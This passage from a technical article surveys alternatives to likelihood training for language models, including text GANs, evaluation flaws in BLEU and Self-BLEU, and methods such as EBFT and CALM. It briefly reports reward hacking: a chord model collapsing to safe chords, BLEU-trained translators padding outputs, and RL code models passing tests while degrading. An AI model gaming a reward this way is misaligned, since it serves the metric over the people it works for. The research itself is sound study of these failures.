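$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)]$$

If half of the discriminator's input texts are human-written, its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$. Training the model until $\alpha$ reaches zero is ordinary statistic matching, with $f$ as the statistic. The discriminator is then trained to find a new $f$ that still separates human from generated text.

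The example model writes "hot coffee" or "iced tea" 40% of the time, although people never do. A discriminator that flags these two texts has an advantage of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%, and no other function does better. But a discriminator that only adds up a score for each word finds no difference, because the model's word frequencies match people's. Adversarial training can remove only the differences that its discriminator can detect. Maximum mean discrepancy also takes the largest difference over a class of functions, but its kernel fixes the class and lets the maximum be calculated directly, whereas a discriminator has to be trained to find it.

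Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images in 2014, use a discriminator $D(x)$ that estimates the probability that $x$ is real. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

and the generator minimises the same quantity. The best possible discriminator is $D = P/(P+Q)$. Against it, the quantity equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\ln 4$, so the generator's only optimum is the true distribution. Real discriminators fall short of this ideal.

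### Discrete tokens and moving targets

An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how making a pixel slightly darker would change its score. A token can't change slightly, so a text generator has no such gradient to learn from. Text GANs therefore usually treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use reinforcement learning. The score covers a whole text, so it is hard to tell which tokens raised or lowered it.

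The reward also changes during training. If people answer "yes" 80% of the time and the model does so 90% of the time, the discriminator learns to treat "yes" as a sign of generated text. The model may then overshoot to 60%, which makes "no" the sign of generated text, and the cycle can repeat. If the discriminator learns too fast, it rejects everything the model writes, so the reward no longer separates better attempts from worse ones.

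### SeqGAN and the temperature test

SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues published in 2017, was an influential early text GAN. Its discriminator scores complete sentences, so SeqGAN scores an unfinished one by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the results. TextGAN, from the same year, used adversarial feature matching, which trains the generator to match the discriminator's internal features of human sentences instead of using the discriminator's final score.

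SeqGAN's main test used an artificial language. An oracle, a small neural network with random weights, generated the training texts, so researchers could compute the exact probability it assigned to anything a model wrote. They ranked models by the average negative log probability of their texts under the oracle, where lower is better. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) collected the published results and added a model trained by maximum likelihood and sampled at three temperatures.

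| Model | Score under the oracle |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

All four GANs beat the likelihood model at its normal temperature but lost to it when its temperature was lowered to 0.4. But the test, like generative perplexity, doesn't measure variety. At a temperature of zero, a likelihood model trained on news wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

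Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature of every model and compared the curves of quality against diversity. They built their own GAN from SeqGAN and improvements in later papers, and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The likelihood model still had the better trade-off. Of the adversarial and related methods they tested, only cooperative training matched it on the artificial language, and cooperative training did worse than the likelihood model on real text. The early GANs had apparently gained quality largely by giving up variety, which lowering the temperature does without any extra training.

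A later GAN, ScratchGAN, came closer in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019). It beat a likelihood model on Wikipedia articles when the two were scored using a distance between embeddings. By another measure, the likelihood model's samples appeared more diverse. The paper concludes that ScratchGAN gives up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

### BLEU and Self-BLEU

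Many of these comparisons measured quality with BLEU, computed against a whole set of human texts instead of one reference translation, and variety with Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU compares each generated text with the model's other texts, so a lower value means more variety. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can do better on both measures without being closer to human text.

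Li and colleagues test a pair of quality and diversity measures by asking whether any distribution can beat human text on both at once. If one can, no divergence (a distance that is zero only for the true distribution) can improve every time both measures do. Some pairs pass. For example, the average log probability of generated text under the true distribution $P$ and the entropy of the generator's distribution $Q$ add up to $-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is highest when $Q$ equals $P$. BLEU and Self-BLEU fail, which Li and colleagues prove for texts of one token, except when the human set contains one text and the generated set two.

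For example, suppose people answer a question "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 30% and "maybe" 10%. BLEU is the chance that a generated answer appears among, say, ten human answers. With two generated answers, Self-BLEU is the chance that they agree.

| Source | Yes / no / maybe | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.957 | 0.460 |
| Model | 50 / 45 / 5 | 0.970 | 0.455 |

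The model scores better on both measures, although its proportions of answers are wrong. Ten human answers nearly always include both a "yes" and a "no", so BLEU scores the two almost equally, and the model can gain variety by making them equally common. It then gives up some of that variety by saying "maybe" less often.

For longer texts, Li and colleagues rely on experiments in which they mixed sentences copied from the human reference set with strings of random tokens. The copies have a perfect BLEU, and the random strings lower Self-BLEU because they share almost no phrases with anything else. When the mixture had the same Self-BLEU as real text, its BLEU with sequences of up to four words was higher than real text's by 0.16 for image captions and 0.21 for news, on a scale from 0 to 1.

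This undermines any ranking of GANs that depends on BLEU and Self-BLEU alone. Caccia and colleagues' conclusion is safer because the likelihood model also won when they trained new language models on the generated text and tested them on human text.

### Folding the discriminator into the model

There is also a theoretical reason for the poor record of text GANs. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argue that a successful discriminator is a recipe for lowering log loss. If $f$ has an advantage $\alpha$ over the model $Q$, the developer can make suspicious texts less likely:

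$$Q'(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{-\alpha f(x)}}{Z}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the kind described in the previous section. Its log loss on human text is lower by

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln Z = \alpha^2 - \left(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f] + \ln Z\right) \ge \frac{\alpha^2}{2}$$

The inequality follows from $\ln Z \le Z-1$ and $e^{-r} \le 1 - r + r^2/2$, which together limit the bracket to $\alpha^2/2$. For the model that puts dashes in 50% of its texts, when people put them in 20% of theirs, a discriminator that looks for dashes has an advantage of 0.3. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 0.045 nats per text. The actual gain is 0.079 nats, and the best tilt gains 0.193.

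If training has found the model with the lowest log loss in a family, no discriminator has an advantage if combining it with the model would give another member of the family. In an exponential family, the slope of the log loss with respect to each parameter equals the advantage of the corresponding statistic. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that picks words independently. A developer could generate text, notice that "the" is too rare, raise its probability and repeat. If this process settles, it ends at the word frequencies of the training text, which the developer could have counted at the start.

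They also prove a converse, that a model with a lower log loss provides a discriminator against the original one if the ratio of the two models' probabilities is bounded. To avoid the infeasible sum in $Z$, they apply the discriminator to one token at a time after a human-written prefix, so the sum covers only the vocabulary.

The argument requires the models to be about as powerful as the discriminators. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling people's ages as equally likely from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum to the age of the oldest person, 119 in the example, which makes about 17% of the population at least 100 years old. A lower maximum would be much harder to tell from the real population, but would give the oldest people a probability of zero. A discriminator could detect the excess of old people, but no model in this family can correct it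 and still give the oldest people a nonzero probability. For a neural network, the corresponding remedy is a larger network, and they suggest training that in the first place.

The gain in log loss can also be too small to notice. Even a perfect discriminator, with an advantage of 1, guarantees a gain of only 0.5 nats per text, or 0.0005 per token over 1,000 tokens. This is why the earlier mixture of a good model and a noise generator can have a good log loss while 99% of its texts are obvious gibberish. A low loss doesn't give the protection unless it is the minimum.

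### Next-token prediction and bounded distinguishers

Theoretical computer scientists have known of a similar connection since 1982, when Yao proved that any program that can distinguish a source's bits from random bits can be turned into a predictor of the source's next bit. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes, the proof replaces the real bits with random ones, one position at a time. The program's output must change at some position, and the change indicates which value of that bit is more likely.

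Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend the idea to language models and to discriminators that read several tokens at once. Their discriminator, which they call a distinguisher, sees a human prefix followed by $k$ more tokens, which are either the real continuation or the model's. Its advantage is an average over all positions in the document. The theorem covers every distinguisher that is a recurrent neural network (a network that reads text in order and keeps a memory) with at most $\ell$ nodes and a limited running time. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, minimising next-token log loss gives, with a probability of at least 0.9, a model against which none of these distinguishers has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The developer needs to try only two model sizes, and the required size is at most proportional to

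$$\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}(\ell + k)$$

It doesn't depend on the length of the document, and nobody has to find or train a distinguisher.

The proof again builds the distinguisher into a slightly larger model, which lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token if the distinguisher has an advantage of $\alpha$. Log loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of increases in size can lower it by more than $\varepsilon^2/4k$. At any other size, the best model must already be indistinguishable, because otherwise the next size up would lower the loss by more than that. A developer who picks a starting size at random from a long enough list will probably avoid the sizes where the loss still falls by more than this threshold. With a window of $k = 10$ tokens and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

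The theorem's assumptions are strong. Training has to find the lowest possible loss at each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The loss is also the true average over all human text, so the theorem doesn't establish how much training data is enough. The model is a recurrent network, while most current language models are transformers. Its size stays manageable, but its running time can grow exponentially with $k$, because the construction goes through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations of ten tokens. Cao and Vempala think this growth is unavoidable for some kinds of text. For example, a small distinguisher can easily check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them is believed to be infeasible, so a practical model could fail that test.

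A distinguisher with a short window can also miss drift. The earlier model has a one in 1,000 chance at each token of switching to random words for good. After a human prefix, it has only about a 1% chance of switching within ten tokens, so no distinguisher with a ten-token window can have an advantage above 0.01. Yet 63% of its 1,000-token texts switch to random words at some point. To rule this out, the window has to be about as long as the text.

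### Discriminators in post-training

The case against GANs depends on a likelihood that developers can compute. They can't compute one for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a discriminator for this case. Its method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. One language model acts as both the policy and the critic, which is the discriminator. The policy reasons and answers the question, and the critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for being right and the policy for fooling it.

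The motivation for the method is that, if the model is always optimal for the current reward, raising the reward on expert answers and lowering it on the model's answers follows the gradient of the likelihood. The adversarial game therefore approximates maximum likelihood, although the final critic, which compares pairs of answers and allows ties, departs from this derivation.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general maths problems. In the poetry task, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than a published one by a person. The table compares RARO with fine-tuning by log loss on the expert answers, the best competing method that doesn't check answers, and reinforcement learning that does.

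| Task (model size) | Fine-tuning | Best competitor | RARO | With answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy (1.5 billion) | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy (7 billion) | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, win rate (7 billion) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Part of the gain over fine-tuning comes from the reasoning itself. With a limit of 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO's accuracy was 33.1%, lower than fine-tuning's, and with 4,096 tokens it was 61.3%. The poetry result is a large improvement, but it is still well below 50%, the score a model would get if the judge couldn't tell its poems from a poet's. None of these scores measures how varied the model's outputs are.

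The old instabilities also came back. Without a store of past answers to train the critic on, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and training collapsed. The smallest model then reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 37.7% for the best competitor. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although the reward on validation prompts rose overall.

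A discriminator can also restrain another reward instead of replacing likelihood. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing it in advance. A reward for harmony led the model to repeat a few safe chords, despite a penalty on KL divergence. They added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in human songs. After a short warm-up, they updated the discriminator only when the model had recently been fooling it, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the model. The table gives results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and the diversity score estimates the number of distinct patterns.

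| Source of chords | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Rewards, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Rewards and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The gain in diversity held up across training runs with three random seeds, but the gain in harmony was only slightly larger than the variation between seeds. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system above an older one for how quickly it adapted and how much in control they felt. That comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the older system also had less training data and lacked a separate reward for variety.

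The discriminator alone did not keep the output sensible. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of hand-written rules from the reward, the model began producing invalid chord sequences, even though no human song contains them. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and didn't raise diversity. Chords have a far smaller vocabulary than text, so these results are only indirect evidence that a discriminator would preserve variety in a language model.

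## Can matching learned features of whole outputs replace likelihood?

A developer can match the averages of thousands of features that a neural network computes from each text, instead of choosing statistics by hand or training a discriminator to find them. Jelassi and colleagues published one such method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), in March 2026. It gave small models higher accuracy than further likelihood training did, and usually a lower log loss. But all of these models had already been trained by maximum likelihood, so the results are stronger evidence for adding feature matching to likelihood training than for replacing it.

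### One reference text per prompt

EBFT's loss is the squared distance between average features from the first section, computed for each prompt and averaged over prompts. Let $\phi_c(x)$ be the feature vector of a prompt $c$ followed by a completion $x$.

The features come from a frozen copy of the model as it was before EBFT. EBFT feeds the prompt and completion into this copy and takes the last token's activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. It scales each of the three vectors to length 1 and joins them into one vector with a few thousand components.

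A training set usually has only one human completion per prompt, so nobody can compute the human average for that prompt. One completion is enough, though, because using it in place of the average only adds the spread of human texts to the expected loss, as with the squared-distance scoring rule earlier. The spread doesn't depend on the model, so the slope of the expected loss stays the same.

Suppose people complete a prompt with "hot tea" or "iced coffee" equally often, and these have the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A model that always writes "hot tea" has average features of $(1,0)$, at a squared distance of 0 from half of the references and 2 from the others, so its average loss is 1. A model that writes each half the time has average features of $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a squared distance of 0.5 from every reference, so its average loss is only 0.5, even though each reference shows just one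 answer. As with log loss, a model has to learn the right proportions from many similar prompts. With only one prompt and one reference, copying the reference would minimize the loss.

### Alignment and diversity

Because tokens can't change by small amounts, EBFT uses reinforcement learning, like most text GANs. Following the slope of the loss amounts to giving each completion the reward

$$r(x) = 2\,\phi_c(x)\cdot\phi_c(y) - 2\,\phi_c(x)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi_c]$$

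The first part, the alignment term, raises the reward when the completion's features resemble those of the reference. The second part, the diversity term, lowers the reward when the completion's features resemble those of the model's other completions. In practice, the model generates several completions, and the diversity term compares each one's features with the average features of the rest.

If every possible completion had its own feature, the alignment term would check whether the completion is identical to the reference, and the diversity term would count identical rollouts. The reward would then be the witness advantage of Arabi and colleagues, except that a single reference would replace the target probability. Learned features give partial credit for completions that are similar but not identical to the reference.

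Without the diversity term, EBFT would just maximise a score. In the earlier example, 60% of translators translate a sentence one way and 40% another. If the two versions have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their average alignment terms are 1.2 and 0.8 whatever the model does, so the model would do best by always giving the majority's version. With the diversity term, if the model gives the majority's version a fraction $a$ of the time, the average reward is $2(0.6-a)$ for that version and $2(a-0.6)$ for the other. Both are zero at $a=0.6$, and the majority's version has a negative average reward if the model gives it more often than that.

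Halving the diversity term's weight would move the best share to 70%, so the right proportions require the full weight. Jelassi and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 and 0.5, log loss on human text rose during training and accuracy was slightly worse than at 1, where log loss fell steadily. When they also added ordinary log loss to the objective with a weight of 0.1, log loss fell about equally fast at all three diversity weights, so a little likelihood training can hide the harm from a weak diversity term.

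### Whitening

Some features vary far more than others or rise and fall together, and these would dominate the loss. Whitening rescales the features to prevent this, using the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_c\phi_c^\top]$, which records how large the features are and how they vary together. If $m$ is the model's average for a prompt and $\mu$ is the human average, the loss becomes

$$(m-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(m-\mu)$$

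If every completion had its own feature, this would equal the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

With learned features, the whitened loss is a lower bound on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is about twice $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ when $P$ and $Q$ are close. Whitened matching should therefore act somewhat like log loss on whole completions when the model is already close to human text. Dividing by $Q(x)$ also gives more weight to rare completions, which barely affect an ordinary squared distance. If people write something 1% of the time and the model writes it 0.1% of the time, the squared error is 0.000081, but the whitened error is 0.081.

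In the experiments, $\Sigma$ was estimated from only four completions per prompt, which changed what the reward measures. Four different vectors with thousands of components are almost certain to be linearly independent, and whitening then makes them exactly perpendicular. The paper proves that the diversity term is then zero for a completion that occurs once, 1.33 for one that occurs twice, and 2 if all four are the same. Two programs that differ in one variable name therefore count as no more alike than two that have nothing in common.

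The alignment term also changes. Most of the reference's vector lies outside the space that the four completions span, which makes the term very small. The researchers therefore rescale it. After rescaling, the squared alignment terms of four different completions always add up to 4, so the rewards show which of the four best account for the reference, but not whether any of them is close to it. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that training with whitening does not explicitly minimise any loss.

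### One training step

For code, each step of EBFT goes as follows:

1. A program takes 16 training texts of up to 1,024 tokens and cuts each one every 8 tokens. At each cut, everything before it is a prompt and the next 8 tokens are the reference, which gives up to 127 pairs per text.
2. The model generates four 8-token completions of each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. It extends all of them in parallel and processes the text they share only once.
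3. The frozen copy computes the features of the completions and references.
4. The program whitens the features, computes the rewards, and subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. The baseline for a completion comes from the others for the same prompt.
5. Training raises the log probability of completions with rewards above the baseline and lowers it for the rest. In some runs, it also lowers the log loss on the human text.

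One pass through 100,000 programming examples took about 36 hours, in an implementation the researchers call under-optimised. Ordinary likelihood training took half an hour on one GPU. The name "energy-based" comes from a version of the objective that includes a penalty on KL divergence. The ideal solution to that version is an exponential tilt of the starting model, but the experiments did not use the penalty.

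### Results on code

The code experiments started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. One baseline was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training by log loss on the solutions. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward for passing all the unit tests, which EBFT did not use. The researchers also tried a warm start, meaning one pass of SFT before EBFT or reinforcement learning.

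The table gives accuracy averaged over three benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which test Python, and MultiPL-E, which translates the HumanEval problems into other programming languages. The model gave either one answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, or 16 randomly sampled answers, at least one of which had to be correct.

| Training | Log loss | Feature-matching loss | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, 16 answers |
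|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| SFT, then EBFT | 0.190 | 0.255 | 53.4% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.389 | 0.402 | 52.4% | 74.9% |

EBFT and reinforcement learning were about equally accurate. EBFT was 1.3 points ahead with one answer, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that gap could easily be due to chance. With a single random answer at a temperature of 0.6, reinforcement learning after a warm start did best, at 52.9% against 51.0% for EBFT. The methods differed much more in log loss, which more than doubled when reinforcement learning began from the base model. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues describe this in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026) as a model that "gets better at passing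 tests while becoming a worse language model".

EBFT reached a lower log loss than SFT, which is surprising because SFT minimises log loss directly. The log loss term in some EBFT runs doesn't explain this, because EBFT reached about 0.25 without it. The researchers point to the link between whitening and KL divergence, which could explain why log loss fell, but not why an approximation lowered it more than minimising it directly. The cause may be the training procedure, since EBFT updated the model after every 16 texts, compared with 64 or 128 for SFT, and used over 70 times as much computing time. An SFT run with the same number of updates and computing budget would be a fairer comparison.

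A second code experiment used 40,000 samples of raw Python, with no questions or tests, so reinforcement learning on test results was impossible. EBFT and SFT ended with almost the same log loss (0.499 and 0.501) and feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), but EBFT was more accurate on HumanEval and MBPP (54.8% against 50.4%). Neither loss explains this gain, so EBFT must have changed something else that affects problem solving.

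The sample programs suggest that EBFT may have made the likeliest answers more complete without changing the average probability of human code, although a few examples can't establish this. One task was to count how often a string occurs in a longer one, including overlaps. After each match, the SFT model's program skipped ahead by the full length of the shorter string, so it would find "aa" only once in "aaa". The EBFT model's program moved ahead by one character and would find it twice. In another task, the SFT model's program broke off in the middle, and the reinforcement learning model's program called a function it never defined.

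The gains also appeared in larger models. EBFT raised HumanEval accuracy from 37% to about 60% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 55% to about 69% for a 7-billion-parameter model. SFT on Python lowered accuracy on other programming languages from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%.

### Results on translation

For translation, Jelassi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 sentence pairs. The reward for reinforcement learning was BLEU, which measures how much a translation's phrasing overlaps with a human translation. They also scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

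| Training | Log loss | Feature-matching loss | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.870 | 0.637 | 0.644 | 0.074 |
| SFT | 1.782 | 0.690 | 0.717 | 0.160 |
| EBFT | 1.670 | 0.578 | 0.725 | 0.182 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 1.671 | 0.580 | 0.734 | 0.185 |
| Reinforcement learning on BLEU | 2.454 | 0.641 | 0.697 | 0.176 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on BLEU | 2.311 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.195 |

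Training the base model with BLEU as the reward gave a higher BLEU than SFT (0.176 against 0.160) but a lower COMET (0.697 against 0.717), a mild Goodhart effect. The reward did help, since COMET rose well above the base model's 0.644, but comparing the two methods on BLEU alone would have led to the wrong choice. Some of the BLEU-trained model's outputs began with a reasonable French translation and then added lists of supposed Portuguese ones. Another translated "no more available rooms" as "more rooms", which lowers BLEU only slightly because most of the words still match.

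A warm start removed the COMET deficit, raising the score to 0.724. But when the researchers sampled 16 translations of each sentence and kept the best, the warm-started model scored 0.781 on COMET, below SFT's 0.795. Starting with likelihood training apparently made BLEU a safer reward, but optimising BLEU still narrowed the range of translations.

The feature-matching loss was no better as a guide to quality. SFT raised COMET from 0.644 to 0.717 while its feature-matching loss worsened from 0.637 to 0.690, so a developer who stopped training whenever this loss got worse would have rejected SFT. Among the trained models in the table, those with the lowest and highest feature-matching losses (0.578 and 0.718) had nearly the same COMET scores (0.725 and 0.724).

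EBFT's advantage over SFT also depended on the kind of text. On news and other general text, SFT had a slightly higher COMET score (0.747 against 0.740). EBFT scored higher (0.737 against 0.703) on Reddit comments full of slang and typing errors, which were unlike the clean training sentences.

### Could a wrong model satisfy the loss?

The researchers argue that with a rich enough feature map, the loss "cannot be fooled by a model that matches some statistics while diverging elsewhere". This is true by definition, since "rich enough" means that matching the average features forces the distributions to match, which makes the loss strictly proper. The researchers only hypothesise that their own features come close to being rich enough.

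Taken literally, the condition can't hold for ordinary text, because a few thousand averages can't determine the probabilities of all possible 8-token completions, as the earlier counting argument showed. Runs that included a log loss term are an exception, but their guarantee comes from likelihood, since adding any amount of log loss makes the combined objective strictly proper.

A wrong solution would also have to work for every prompt, and a network trained on many prompts may never find one. The fall in log loss is good evidence that these models did not find one. In the runs without a log loss term, log loss still fell below that of SFT, even though nothing in the objective directly rewarded a high probability for the human completion. The features evidently constrained the models well in practice, at least near the starting point.

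It is less clear that the features need to capture meaning. Giving the feature network random weights made the results only modestly worse, and replacing the network with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. Whitening may explain this. With four completions, the diversity term detects only repeats, so it is the same for any network that gives different completions linearly independent vectors. Random weights can then affect only the alignment term. Removing whitening, or averaging the activations over all tokens instead of using the last one, worsened the results more than random weights did.

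EBFT's training can also miss faults that mostly appear later in an output, because it used completions of only 8 tokens for code and 4 for translation. The model described earlier, which has a one in 1,000 chance at each token of switching to random words for good, would show the fault in only 0.8% of its 8-token completions. Without whitening, this would add less than 0.0003 to the loss, because the loss depends on the square of that share. In the experiments, however, EBFT also matched features better than SFT on completions much longer than 8 tokens, so what it learned carried over to some extent.

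None of this tests whether EBFT could train a model from scratch. An untrained model's completions would be random tokens, and the connection between whitening and log loss holds only when the model is already close to human text. The researchers recommend EBFT as a stage after likelihood training. EBFT also relies on token probabilities in every update, because it raises the log probability of completions with high rewards.

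### Predicting vectors with an energy score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, went further and trained a text generator from scratch without using the generator's likelihood. Their model, CALM, produces four tokens at a time. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it, first turns each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers. CALM reads the text so far and produces the next vector, which the autoencoder's decoder turns back into tokens.

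CALM predicts a vector rather than a token, so it can't list a probability for every possible output as an ordinary model does. It feeds random noise and a summary of the text so far into a small network at the end of the model, and each draw of noise gives one possible next vector. This makes the distribution easy to sample from but provides no way to compute the probability of a given vector.

Training uses the energy score, a strictly proper rule that needs only samples. Written as a loss, it is

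$$S(Q,y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim Q}\|x-x'\|$$

where $y$ is the real next vector and $x$ and $x'$ are independent samples from the model. The first term pulls the samples towards the real vector. The second rewards them for being far apart, like the diversity term in EBFT. At each step, the program draws eight samples from the model and compares them with 100 slightly different versions of the real vector. Vectors can change gradually, so training can adjust the samples directly and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

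Suppose the real next vector is a single number, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the expected loss for three models under the score and under a version that uses squared distances.

| Model's output | Energy score | With squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With plain distances, the true distribution is the only best solution. Squaring the distances reduces the formula to $2\|\mathbb{E}_Q[x]-y\|^2$, which depends on the model only through its average. A model that always outputs 0.5 then does as well as the true distribution, although 0.5 never occurs. This formula is twice EBFT's loss without whitening, with the vector itself as the features.

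### BrierLM

CALM doesn't provide a likelihood, so Shao and colleagues compared it with ordinary models using the Brier score. In the form where higher is better, the score is $2Q(y)-\sum_x Q(x)^2$, where $y$ is the real text and $Q(x)$ is the model's probability of generating $x$. It can be estimated from two samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by adding one point for each sample that equals $y$ and subtracting one point if the samples equal each other. The average of this estimate is exactly the Brier score.

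On the question that people answer "yes" 80% of the time, a model that answers in the right proportions scores 0.68 on average, and one that always answers "yes" scores 0.60. The second model matches the human answers more often, 80% of the time against 68%, so counting only matches would favour it. Subtracting a point for identical samples corrects this.

BrierLM is 100 times the geometric mean of the estimates for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens after a human-written prefix. Across ordinary models at different stages of training, its correlation with log loss was −0.966, so the two measures nearly always ranked models the same way.

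That agreement might not extend to models with other training objectives. In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained a translation model by log loss and then fine-tuned it with the Brier score on each token. The Brier score and BLEU improved, but log loss became significantly worse. A model trained without likelihood could therefore have a better BrierLM than an ordinary model but a worse log loss, and nobody can check whether this is true of CALM. BrierLM also scores no more than four tokens after each human prefix, so it can't detect drift in long texts.

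### How CALM compares with likelihood training

Shao and colleagues trained CALM and ordinary transformers on about 230 billion tokens and tested them on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the total computation for training and the computation for generating one token.

| Model | Parameters | Training ($10^{20}$ operations) | Generation ($10^8$ operations per token) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
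| Transformer, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

The medium CALM came close to the small transformer with 44% less computation in training and 34% less in generation. At the largest size, the saving in generation remains, but the saving in training seems to disappear. Interpolating between the medium and large transformers suggests that a transformer trained with as much computation as the largest CALM would also score about 8.5.

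These savings come from handling four tokens at once, not from the energy score. When CALM produced one token at a time, it needed more computation than a transformer and scored lower. The researchers attribute this to the harder task of predicting a continuous vector. In their 2024 experiments, Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch with log loss, the Brier score and another strictly proper scoring rule. All three have the same ideal solution, but the models trained with log loss learned fastest and reached the best results.

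The experiments with CALM also show that training can fail when the features don't determine the distribution. A smaller version had a BrierLM score of 4.70 with plain distances. With squared distances, the loss depends only on the average vector, and matching averages from scratch gave a score of 0. This doesn't show that EBFT would fail in the same way, because its features are much richer than CALM's 128 numbers. EBFT starts from a likelihood-trained model, so it avoids this risk without testing whether its features would be enough from scratch.

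CALM still uses likelihood, but only to train its autoencoder. Shao and colleagues used log loss to train it to reconstruct each group of four tokens from its vector, which it does with over 99.9% accuracy. They added noise during this training because otherwise a tiny error in a vector could make the decoder produce unrelated words. The autoencoder processes each group separately, so CALM relies entirely on the energy score to learn which groups tend to follow one another.

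Some common techniques are harder without probabilities. To sample at a temperature of 0.5, for example, a program can draw two groups of tokens and keep them only if they are identical, since a group with probability $p$ comes up twice with probability $p^2$. This rejects most draws, so the researchers also built a faster approximation that looks for repeats in a batch. Matching an ordinary model at a temperature of 0.5 took a batch of about 200 samples. Reinforcement learning usually works by raising the log probability of good outputs. CALM can't compute log probabilities, so a developer would need a different way of updating the model to apply EBFT to it.

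## Is text that matches human statistics better text?

The developer Rosmine presented Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT) in May 2026 in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*. DFT made a model's text more like human web text on most measures, and judge models preferred the result to text from ordinary fine-tuning. But one of those judges gave far higher scores to text from leading chatbots, which was much less like the human sample. Studies with human readers suggest that whether matching human statistics improves text depends on which human texts a developer matches and who reads the result.

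### Distribution Fine Tuning

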